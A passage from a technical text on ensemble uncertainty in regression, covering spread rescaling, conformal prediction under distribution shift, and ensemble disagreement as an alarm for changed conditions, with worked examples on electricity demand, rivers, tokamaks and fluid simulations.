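The ratio of error to spread also depends on how the days are grouped. Grouping by observed flow tends to put underpredicted days in the top tenth, because a day can land there when the river rises far more than the networks predicted. The average error in that group was 1.30 millimetres a day. Grouping by predicted flow, which is known before the outcome, lowered the top group's average error to 0.25 and its ratio from 5.8 to 4.3. A forecaster who sees a high prediction can therefore expect errors of about four times the spread. The figure of 18 for record floods comes from grouping by observed flow, so it describes floods that can be identified only afterwards, and the study gives no counterpart by predicted flow.

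### Rescaling the spread

The simplest repair is to multiply every spread by one constant, fitted on past predictions. *An ensemble prediction method for forecasting sap flux density and water-use* (2026), which predicts how much water trees draw up through their trunks, uses the factor

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\sum_m w_m\,(f_{m,t}-y_t)^2}{\sum_t s_t^2}},$$

where t runs over past times, w_m is the weight of member m, and s_t² is the weighted variance of the members.

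The numerator of γ uses the errors of the individual members, not the error of their mean. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the ambiguity, so γ can never be less than 1. Suppose that actual demand was 103 GWh on day A and 90 GWh on day B. The members' average squared errors are then 11 and 270, the ambiguities are 2 and 170, and γ is √(281/172), or 1.28, which widens the spread. The ensemble mean's errors were 3 and 10 GWh, and using them instead gives √(109/172), or 0.80, which narrows it. A user who relies on the ensemble mean needs the second factor, though a real estimate requires data from far more than two days.

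Multiplying the spread by a constant works if errors grow in proportion to the spread. The rain ensemble's ratio of spread to error stayed near 0.43 at every lead time tested, so a factor of about 2.3 would correct the average spread at each one. Constant factors also worked in the car study for cars of a familiar shape.

The river ensemble does not meet this condition. Gallant and Wilson plotted the logarithm of the typical error against the logarithm of the spread for the nine lower groups of predicted flow. The slope was 1.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.20 to 1.41, whereas proportional growth would give a slope of 1. The typical error thus grows like s^1.3, so when the spread rises tenfold, the error rises about twentyfold. Multiplying the spread by a constant does not correct this, because the ratio of error to spread still grows like s^0.3. If a forecaster picks the constant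 that makes a 95 per cent interval correct at a medium spread, the interval at ten times that spread is about half as wide as it should be, and if errors are normal it covers about 67 per cent of them.

Constant noise cannot explain a slope above 1, because it adds the same amount to the errors at every flow and so would make them grow more slowly than the spread. The error that the spread omits here must therefore grow faster than the spread.

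#### Factors that depend on the input

If the needed factor changes with the flow, a developer can fit a different factor for each range of flows, and Gallant and Wilson recommend this kind of correction. Isotonic regression is a more flexible version. It fits a step function that never decreases from the predicted variance to the observed squared error, so the predictions keep the same ranking by variance, apart from ties.

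Fitting the correction to the spread is difficult when the ensemble is small. Some of the days with the largest spreads have them by chance, and their errors are smaller than the spread suggests, which makes the fitted slope of squared error against variance too flat. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined this effect in forecasts made several weeks ahead by the European weather centre ECMWF. Over about 85 per cent of the area, the slopes did not differ significantly from what the limited number of members alone would produce, so a flat slope by itself is weak evidence of a bad ensemble.

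Any fitted correction also lacks supporting data outside the range of spreads it was fitted to. If the largest spread among past forecasts was 10 GWh and the errors at that spread were 15 GWh, a step function also assigns 15 GWh to a day with a spread of 30 GWh.

### Members that predict their own noise

Some developers give each member a second output, the variance σ² that it expects around its own prediction μ. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution,

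$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma^2 .$$

A large σ² makes the first term small but the second large. The sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar examples. The ensemble can then estimate the aleatoric part of the total variance as well as the epistemic part, by adding the average of the members' predicted variances to the variance of their means:

$$\sigma_{\text{tot}}^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

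Unlike the spread alone, this repair accounts for errors that all members make on the training data. Each member learns its variance from the size of its own errors, so a shared error increases the first term even though it does not affect the second. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* includes a short argument that the total should even exceed the squared error of the ensemble mean. If every member's predicted variance matched its own squared error, the first term would equal the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the ambiguity. The second term is also the ambiguity, so the total would be the squared error of the mean plus twice the ambiguity. The total can therefore be too small only if the members underestimate their own squared errors by more than twice the ambiguity on average.

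One study used ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules. One set of ensembles trained only on 5,000 accurate energies, which take a lot of computation to produce. The other first trained on 50,000 approximate energies, which take less, and then on the accurate ones. A calculation of this kind gives the same energy every time, so there was no noise to learn, and the variance the networks predicted tracked their remaining errors on the training examples. Those errors kept shrinking during training, while the errors on unseen structures did not. By the end of training in the second set, the predicted variance was between ten and a hundred times smaller than the squared error on unseen structures. The disagreement between members shrank less, so including it reduced the underestimate.

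For their main results the researchers stopped each network at its best point on separate validation data, which in the second set came after only one to three passes through the accurate energies. They then tested two kinds of novelty. On molecules absent from training, the total variance remained about as well calibrated as before. On distorted, higher-energy shapes of familiar molecules, it did not. The table gives the calibration error, which is the gap between the total variance and the actual squared error, divided by the total variance and averaged over 15 groups of structures. Zero is perfect, and a value above 1 can arise only if the predicted variance is too small in some groups:

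| Training | Familiar energies | Familiar energies, after isotonic regression | High energies | High energies, after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate energies only | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 6.42 |
| Cheap energies first | 0.43 | 0.15 | 2.97 | 8.11 |

The correction more than halved the calibration error at familiar energies but increased it several times at high ones, because the fitted function could not assign a variance larger than any in its validation data. The ranking by variance, however, improved from familiar to high energies. For the networks trained first on energies that took little computation to calculate, the rank correlation between total variance and squared error rose from 0.46 to 0.64. As with the rivers, the ensemble could be used to identify which structures would have large errors, but not to estimate how large.

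### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals without modelling the errors. The simplest version records the model's absolute error on each of n examples held out of training, and uses a high quantile of these errors as the half-width of every future interval. For a permitted miss rate α, the half-width is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

With 19 past days and a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 18. The method works by the same counting argument that gave the coverage of the members' range. If tomorrow is a day like the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among all the errors. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the past errors only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The interval therefore contains the true value with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Dewolf stresses that the method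 assumes no particular shape for the distribution of errors and that the guarantee holds for a finite number of examples. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but the intervals are wide.

An ensemble can make these intervals vary from input to input. The developer divides the error of each past forecast by that forecast's spread, then multiplies the quantile of these scores by the spread of the new forecast. The largest of the six towns' scores is 2.5. If a seventh town is like the others, the probability that its score is no higher is at least 6 in 7. If its spread is 4 GWh, its interval is the ensemble mean plus or minus 10 GWh.

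The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so the intervals may still miss every flood. The version with the spread also rescales it by one constant, chosen more carefully. For the river ensemble, the intervals would be right on average but too wide at low flows and too narrow at high ones. No method can guarantee the stated coverage for every single input from a finite sample.

The guarantee also requires that past and future examples be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If a demand model's past errors come from mild months, a severe frost violates this condition.

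#### Coverage when conditions change

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) compared ten methods, including ensembles and conformal prediction, for estimating the uncertainty of networks that predict a number from an image, such as the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound scan. They adjusted each method's intervals to contain exactly 90 per cent of the true values in a validation set, then applied the same adjustment to test images.

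Coverage stayed close to 90 per cent when the test images came from the same source. When networks trained on images with 50 to 150 cells had to count between 1 and 200, the coverage of an ensemble whose members also predicted noise fell to about 59 per cent. Across the five standard methods, coverage was 60 to 80 per cent on heart scans from a different phase of the heartbeat and mostly 55 to 70 per cent on tissue images from other hospitals. None of the five reached 90 per cent on any of the six real data sets. Ensembles were among the better methods. Conformal prediction also failed, and the researchers warned that its guarantee could give users "a false sense of security".

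*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, confirmed the failure and showed more precisely where it occurs. Its models aimed for 90 per cent coverage and reached between 84 and nearly 100 per cent on validation data, but between 12 and 100 per cent on later data. A variant that adjusts as new outcomes arrive restored average coverage, but its predictions became much less informative.

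Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, with intervals meant to cover 95 per cent of the true values. Each successive test moved further from the training conditions. For a power plant, the first test used hours like those in training, the second had a higher share of hot hours, and the third contained only hours hotter than any in training. In the first test, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent on every data set. In the third, average coverage was between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always return an interval, and no method was consistently better than the rest.

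The ensemble of five networks ranked its errors correctly even then, but its intervals were too narrow. Lawal and colleagues attribute this to such networks extrapolating in roughly straight lines beyond their data. The lines may run side by side, and the spread grows only if they diverge. Tuning did not help, and improvements on the training conditions had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements in the third test.

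The twelfth method weights past errors by how closely their conditions resemble the new ones. If no past case is similar enough, it returns an infinite interval, which gives the user no information. In the third test it did this for 85 per cent of cases on average, and for 98 per cent on the five data sets where the new conditions lay outside the old range. An infinite interval is sensible for a heatwave beyond the record, but the method returns one only when the inputs look unfamiliar. In two of the data sets they looked familiar even though conditions had changed. Jet engines developed a fault that was absent from training while their sensor readings stayed in the usual range, and an air-quality sensor went through its first winter, when the same readings meant something different. Weighting by similarity cannot correct for this kind of change, because past cases with the same inputs had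 different outcomes.

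## Disagreement as a warning that conditions have changed

Prediction intervals lose coverage when conditions change, so users need a way to notice the change, ideally before the true values arrive. Zuin and Veloso propose using ensemble disagreement to detect such distribution shift, because they expect good models to make different predictions on unfamiliar data.

Krogh and Vedelsby's bound implies that ensemble members with small errors on familiar data must nearly agree there. They may disagree on other data, but they don't have to.

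### Changed inputs and changed relations

A regression problem consists of inputs x and targets y, whose joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Zuin and Veloso call a change in P(x) covariate drift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift. For a demand model, a record heatwave is covariate drift because it changes the inputs, while a lockdown that closes offices is concept drift because it changes how demand depends on the weather and the date. Both kinds of drift can happen at once.

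After training, each member is a fixed function of the inputs, so the spread depends only on the inputs. If the inputs keep their old distribution, the spread does too, no matter how much the relation between inputs and target has changed. Suppose a lockdown cuts demand on day A from 100 to 91 GWh. The weather and the date are the same, so the five members still forecast 98 to 102 GWh and the spread is still 1.6 GWh.

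Which kind of shift an event causes depends on the model's inputs. If the demand model had an input for lockdown strictness, the lockdown would be a shift in the inputs. The ensemble members might still agree, because that input would have been zero on every training day. A decision tree cannot split on a column with only one value, so an ensemble of trees would ignore it. A check for values outside the training range would flag the change immediately.

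Even a change in the inputs raises the spread only if the members react differently to it. Suppose that each member's forecast rises in a straight line with temperature, by g_m GWh per degree. After a rise of δ degrees, the variance of the forecasts is

$$s^2(\delta)=\operatorname{Var}(f)+2\delta\operatorname{Cov}(f,g)+\delta^2\operatorname{Var}(g),$$

where f stands for the members' forecasts before the rise. The table starts from day A's forecasts and compares five members that all add 2 GWh per degree with five that add 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 GWh:

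| Rise in temperature | Ensemble mean (GWh) | Spread, equal slopes (GWh) | Spread, different slopes (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 degrees | 104 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 degrees | 120 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Both ensembles have the same mean, and therefore the same error, at every temperature. In the ensemble with equal slopes, the spread stays constant as the temperature rises. In the ensemble with different slopes, the member with the lowest forecast also has the steepest slope, so the spread falls to zero before it rises, and a modest shift in temperature can reduce disagreement.

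Ensemble members are more likely to react differently to changed conditions if they use different inputs. If a thermometer fails, for example, only the members that use temperature change their forecasts. Zuin and Veloso build their ensembles this way, and add that the unaffected inputs may still allow accurate predictions.

Zuin and Veloso note that a model may not need retraining when only its inputs change, because the relation it learned still holds. This is true only if the model also learned that relation correctly for the new inputs, which is doubtful for temperatures outside its training data.

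### The Brazilian electricity study

Zuin and Veloso tested their hypothesis on Brazil's daily electricity consumption. Zuin's doctoral thesis, *Ensemble Learning through Rashomon Sets* (2023), describes the study in more detail. The researchers aimed to predict what consumption would have been without abnormal events, so that the gap between predicted and actual consumption would show an event's effect. The inputs were the date and weather variables such as temperature, humidity, wind and rain. They removed atypical events from the data and divided consumption by its long-term growth trend, so the values to predict were around 1.

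They then built the ensemble in four steps:

1. They trained 100,000 models, each on a different subset of the inputs.
2. They kept the models whose average percentage error was below a limit. A limit of 7 per cent kept 82,114 models, and the weak ones clustered together. A limit of 5 per cent kept 4,064, which formed more meaningful groups.
3. They grouped these models by explanation, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.
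4. They searched for a good representative of each group, adding inputs where these helped. The thesis shows eleven members.

To check that the members would diverge under changed conditions, Zuin and Veloso added random noise to the inputs. Without noise the predictions nearly matched, and with more noise they spread further apart, while their mean stayed about the same. The researchers concede that such noise may not resemble real changes. It alters each input independently, whereas a heatwave changes temperature, humidity and the heat index together. The test shows that the members react differently to noisy inputs, which is necessary for a warning, but not that they react differently to a heatwave.

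Zuin and Veloso measured agreement with the coefficient of variation, which they call the "coefficient of variance". Most predictions had a coefficient below 0.05, and for these they expected an average percentage error below 4 per cent. The error rose with the coefficient.

They read the 0.05 level off the same curve that demonstrates the relationship, and report no test of it on separate data. They also did not compare the coefficient with the plain spread, though the two should rank days almost identically here. Because consumption is divided by its trend, predictions stay near 1, and a spread of 0.05 gives a coefficient of 5.6 per cent for a prediction of 0.9 and 4.5 per cent for a prediction of 1.1. The study therefore supports using disagreement in general, but does not show that dividing it by the mean helps.

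The researchers then trained the ensemble on 2014 to 2018 and applied it to later periods. The last column gives the highest mark on the scale of the thesis's chart of members' average errors:

| Period | Unusual events | Coefficient | Highest mark on error scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 (training) | None | 0.03 | 4% |
| 2019 | None | 0.04 | 4% |
| May 2020 | Pandemic restrictions | 0.14 | 10% |
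| October 2020 | Record heatwave | 0.11 | 4% |

### What happened in May 2020

Zuin and Veloso conclude that the jump in disagreement in May came from weather that was already unusual, and that pandemic restrictions hid the weather's effect on consumption. They reject the pandemic as the cause because none of the members had inputs describing it, so it should have made all of them miss by about the same amount. Zuin adds that the ensemble could detect the shift in weather months before October's heatwave.

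The first part of this argument is sound if the coefficient describes the members' predictions. A lockdown cannot change the forecasts of models that have no information about it. A fall in the mean prediction cannot explain the jump either, because the mean would have had to fall by about 70 per cent to raise the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.14.

The case for unusual weather is weaker. It rests on ruling out the pandemic, and the researchers do not test it directly by comparing the weather of May 2020 with that of earlier Mays. They also compare disagreement in one month with disagreement over a whole year, so part of the jump is seasonal if the ensemble members always disagree more in May than on average.

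#### A problem with the October figure

The October coefficient of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with the errors. By Krogh and Vedelsby's lower bound, eleven members with that coefficient must have a root-mean-square error of at least 10 per cent of the ensemble mean. If the errors are roughly normal, their average size is at least 8 per cent, but the chart's scale is marked only up to 4 per cent. Errors that small would be possible only if nearly all the disagreement each day came from one member that missed by more than a third, and that member changed from day to day.

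One possible explanation is that the coefficients for these periods measure how much the members' average errors differ, rather than how much their predictions differ. The thesis gives each coefficient alongside a chart of those errors, and Zuin and Veloso describe the members' performance in 2020 as erratic. If the coefficients do measure differences in error, the pandemic alone could have caused the jump.

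Suppose that one member always forecasts 99 GWh and another 101. On ordinary days demand is 97 or 103 GWh equally often, so both members have an average error of 3 GWh. During a lockdown demand falls by 9 GWh, to 88 or 94, and the average errors become 8 and 10 GWh. The coefficient of variation of these errors rises from zero to 11 per cent (with M as the divisor in the standard deviation), although neither forecast has changed. Calculating this coefficient also requires the true demand, so it could not serve as an early warning.

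Disagreement in October was almost three times as high as in 2019, yet the charted errors fit on the same scale. If the coefficient does describe predictions, disagreement would have been a correct sign of unusual weather but would have overstated its effect on accuracy.

How the members learned about heat may also affect their disagreement. They are gradient-boosted trees, which predict the same consumption for every temperature above the range they trained on. In one simulation, such a model's curve became flat above about 27 °C. Zuin therefore enlarged the training data by 10 per cent with artificial days between 10 and 49 °C, and estimated their consumption with a linear regression. This makes predictions in extreme heat more plausible, but members that learn from the same regression also share its errors there.

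#### The rationing of 2001

Brazil's electricity rationing of 2001 is a clearer example of a changed relation. After a long drought left reservoirs low, the government introduced measures to cut consumption by 20 per cent. From June 2001 to January 2002, consumption averaged 18.1 per cent below the prediction in the Center-West region, 19.1 per cent below in the North and 18.9 per cent below in the Northeast. If a model's only inputs are the weather and the date, its inputs on those days were not necessarily unusual. A similar shortfall on day A would mean demand of about 82 GWh against five forecasts of 98 to 102.

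Here, disagreement instead helps identify the cause of the gap. If the members agree, unusual weather is a less likely cause, which strengthens the case that rationing caused it. Zuin and Veloso do not report a coefficient for 2001, so they did not make this check. Even if the members had agreed, they could all have shared the same error.

The study gives the 2001 gap as −18.1 per cent "(±1.6%)" and the gap for April to June 2020 as −8.87 ± 1.2 per cent. The plus-or-minus figures probably do not measure the ensemble's disagreement, because Zuin, Buechler and colleagues (2023) had already published identical figures from a single gradient-boosting model in *Extreme event counterfactual analysis of electricity consumption in Brazil*. They do not define the plus-or-minus, and they obtained their prediction ranges separately, by estimating the 5th and 95th percentiles of consumption. Zuin's slides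 on the same model, *Revealing the Impact of Extreme Events on Electricity Consumption in Brazil*, attach plus-or-minus figures to accuracy scores, such as an average error of 2.7 ± 0.3 per cent.

It is unclear from the size of the figures what they mean. If errors are normal, an average error of 2.7 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 per cent, about twice the reported 1.6. The standard error of an average over 245 independent days would be only about 0.2 per cent. The figures should not be used as evidence about the members' agreement.

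### Another tokamak and other car shapes

In fusion research, a model may have to work on a different machine from the one that supplied its data. Kumar and colleagues' networks predict how fast a plasma moves out of control. They used 10,162 measured plasma states from the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and 8,734 simulated scenarios for SPARC, a high-field machine with a different plasma shape. The average error was 5.4 per second on C-Mod and 12.7 per second on SPARC. The training data also included simulated SPARC cases, so the SPARC error does not measure how a model trained only on C-Mod would perform on SPARC.

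Some inputs are matrices that describe the machine's conductors, and these matrices are the same for every plasma state on that machine. If an ensemble were trained on only one machine, its members' disagreement on another machine would therefore depend partly on their random starting weights, as it does for a new public holiday in the demand example.

All members of an ensemble would share any errors in the training targets, so their disagreement would not reveal those errors. Kumar and colleagues calculated every growth rate with the same physics code, and they say their model's errors measure agreement with this code rather than with future SPARC experiments.

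The alarm level must also suit both machines. Kumar and colleagues set it at twice the average spread over the validation cases. If the typical spread is 5 per second on C-Mod and 12 on SPARC, and the validation set mixes the machines in the same proportions as the full data, the average is about 8.2 and the alarm level is about 16.5. That is 3.3 times the typical spread on C-Mod but only 1.4 times that on SPARC, so the alarm would miss changes on C-Mod and go off too often on SPARC. Using a separate average for each machine avoids this.

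Tangsali and colleagues applied car-surface models trained on fastbacks to notchbacks and estate cars. They show the result for a method that adds a Gaussian process to a neural network. Its uncertainty rose around the altered rear of the car, most strongly for estates. This method compares the network's internal representation of each input with those learned in training, but it can still fail if the network represents an unfamiliar shape like a familiar one. Ensemble disagreement includes no comparison with the training data, so Tangsali and colleagues say that researchers must test whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

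An alarm's sensitivity also depends on how the system combines many outputs into one score. If the spread triples on a tenth of the car's surface and stays the same elsewhere, the average spread rises by only 20 per cent. An alarm based on the average could miss a change that is obvious on a map of the surface. A high percentile of the spread would rise more.

### Returning to the full simulation

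A warning is most useful when the user can act on it. *Divergence-aware adaptive prediction framework for accelerating CFD simulations of unsteady flows* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts fluid flow past a cylinder. A conventional solver first simulates part of the flow. The system compresses the results into a few numbers per time step, and a neural network learns to predict the next values from the previous ones. The network then continues the forecast using its own predictions as inputs, so its errors accumulate.

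While the forecast runs, the system monitors an ensemble's uncertainty and estimates a limit for it, rather than fixing the limit in advance. If the uncertainty stays above the limit, the system stops the forecast, runs the solver to produce new data, retrains the network and resumes. None of this requires true values during the forecast. The alarms came at about the time predictions of the lift force on the cylinder began to deteriorate.

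Zou and colleagues also changed the speed of the incoming fluid. They report that the system detected the change, returned to the solver and recovered reliable predictions. The network takes recent flow values as input, and during a forecast these are its own predictions. If the method works as described, a speed change in the middle of a forecast would therefore not affect the network's inputs until the solver ran again. Disagreement may still rise as the forecast gets longer, which would limit how long the change could go unnoticed.

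The system can also return to the solver on a fixed schedule. With an update after every 200 time steps, it ran about 92 times as fast as the solver alone. Zou and colleagues describe the schedule as simple and robust, and the alarm as a way to avoid unnecessary solver runs. Scheduled checks catch errors that all members share, which an alarm based on disagreement misses.

### Choosing and checking an alarm level

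A developer can set the alarm level from the disagreement on days with familiar conditions that no member trained on. Training days are unsuitable because the members fit them closely. In the Brazilian study, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.03 in the training years to 0.04 in 2019, although nothing unusual had happened. By the counting argument behind conformal prediction, an alarm set at the fifth-highest disagreement among 99 days not used in training will sound on about 5 per cent of similar days. These days should cover all seasons, or the level may not suit the seasons left out.

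Neighbouring data points can be nearly identical, so the developer should assign whole blocks of time to either training or testing, as Kumar and colleagues did with entire plasma discharges. Otherwise the test data are almost copies of the training data, and the level comes out too low.

The false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many real changes the alarm catches. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing scores on both familiar and deliberately shifted cases before relying on the scores. A demand forecaster could train the ensemble members without the hottest days on record, then check whether disagreement exceeds the alarm level on those days and whether the errors are larger too. Adding random noise to the inputs is easier but less realistic.

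Suppose that conditions are unusual on 20 of 1,000 days, and that the developer is choosing between two levels:

| | Unusual days caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 25% |
| Higher level | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 50% |

Most alarms at the lower level are false, but it misses 4 unusual days instead of 10. It causes 39 more false alarms and 6 fewer misses, so it is the better choice if a missed day is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. As with a limit for withholding predictions, the developer should check the chosen level on separate data.

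Requiring several high readings in a row, as Zou and colleagues do, reduces false alarms. If each familiar day had an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the level, three consecutive days would all exceed it about once in 8,000 cases. The real rate would be higher because unusual weather often lasts for days. Requiring three readings also delays every genuine alarm by two days.

Zuin and Veloso acknowledge that without true values, nobody can tell whether only the inputs have changed or the relation between inputs and output has changed as well. Electricity operators receive the true values soon after each day ends. With a typical error of about 3.4 per cent, the 18 per cent gap of 2001 would have stood out on its first day, and the 9 per cent gap of 2020 after a few days. An operator can therefore monitor disagreement before each forecast and actual errors afterwards, with a separate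 alarm level for each.
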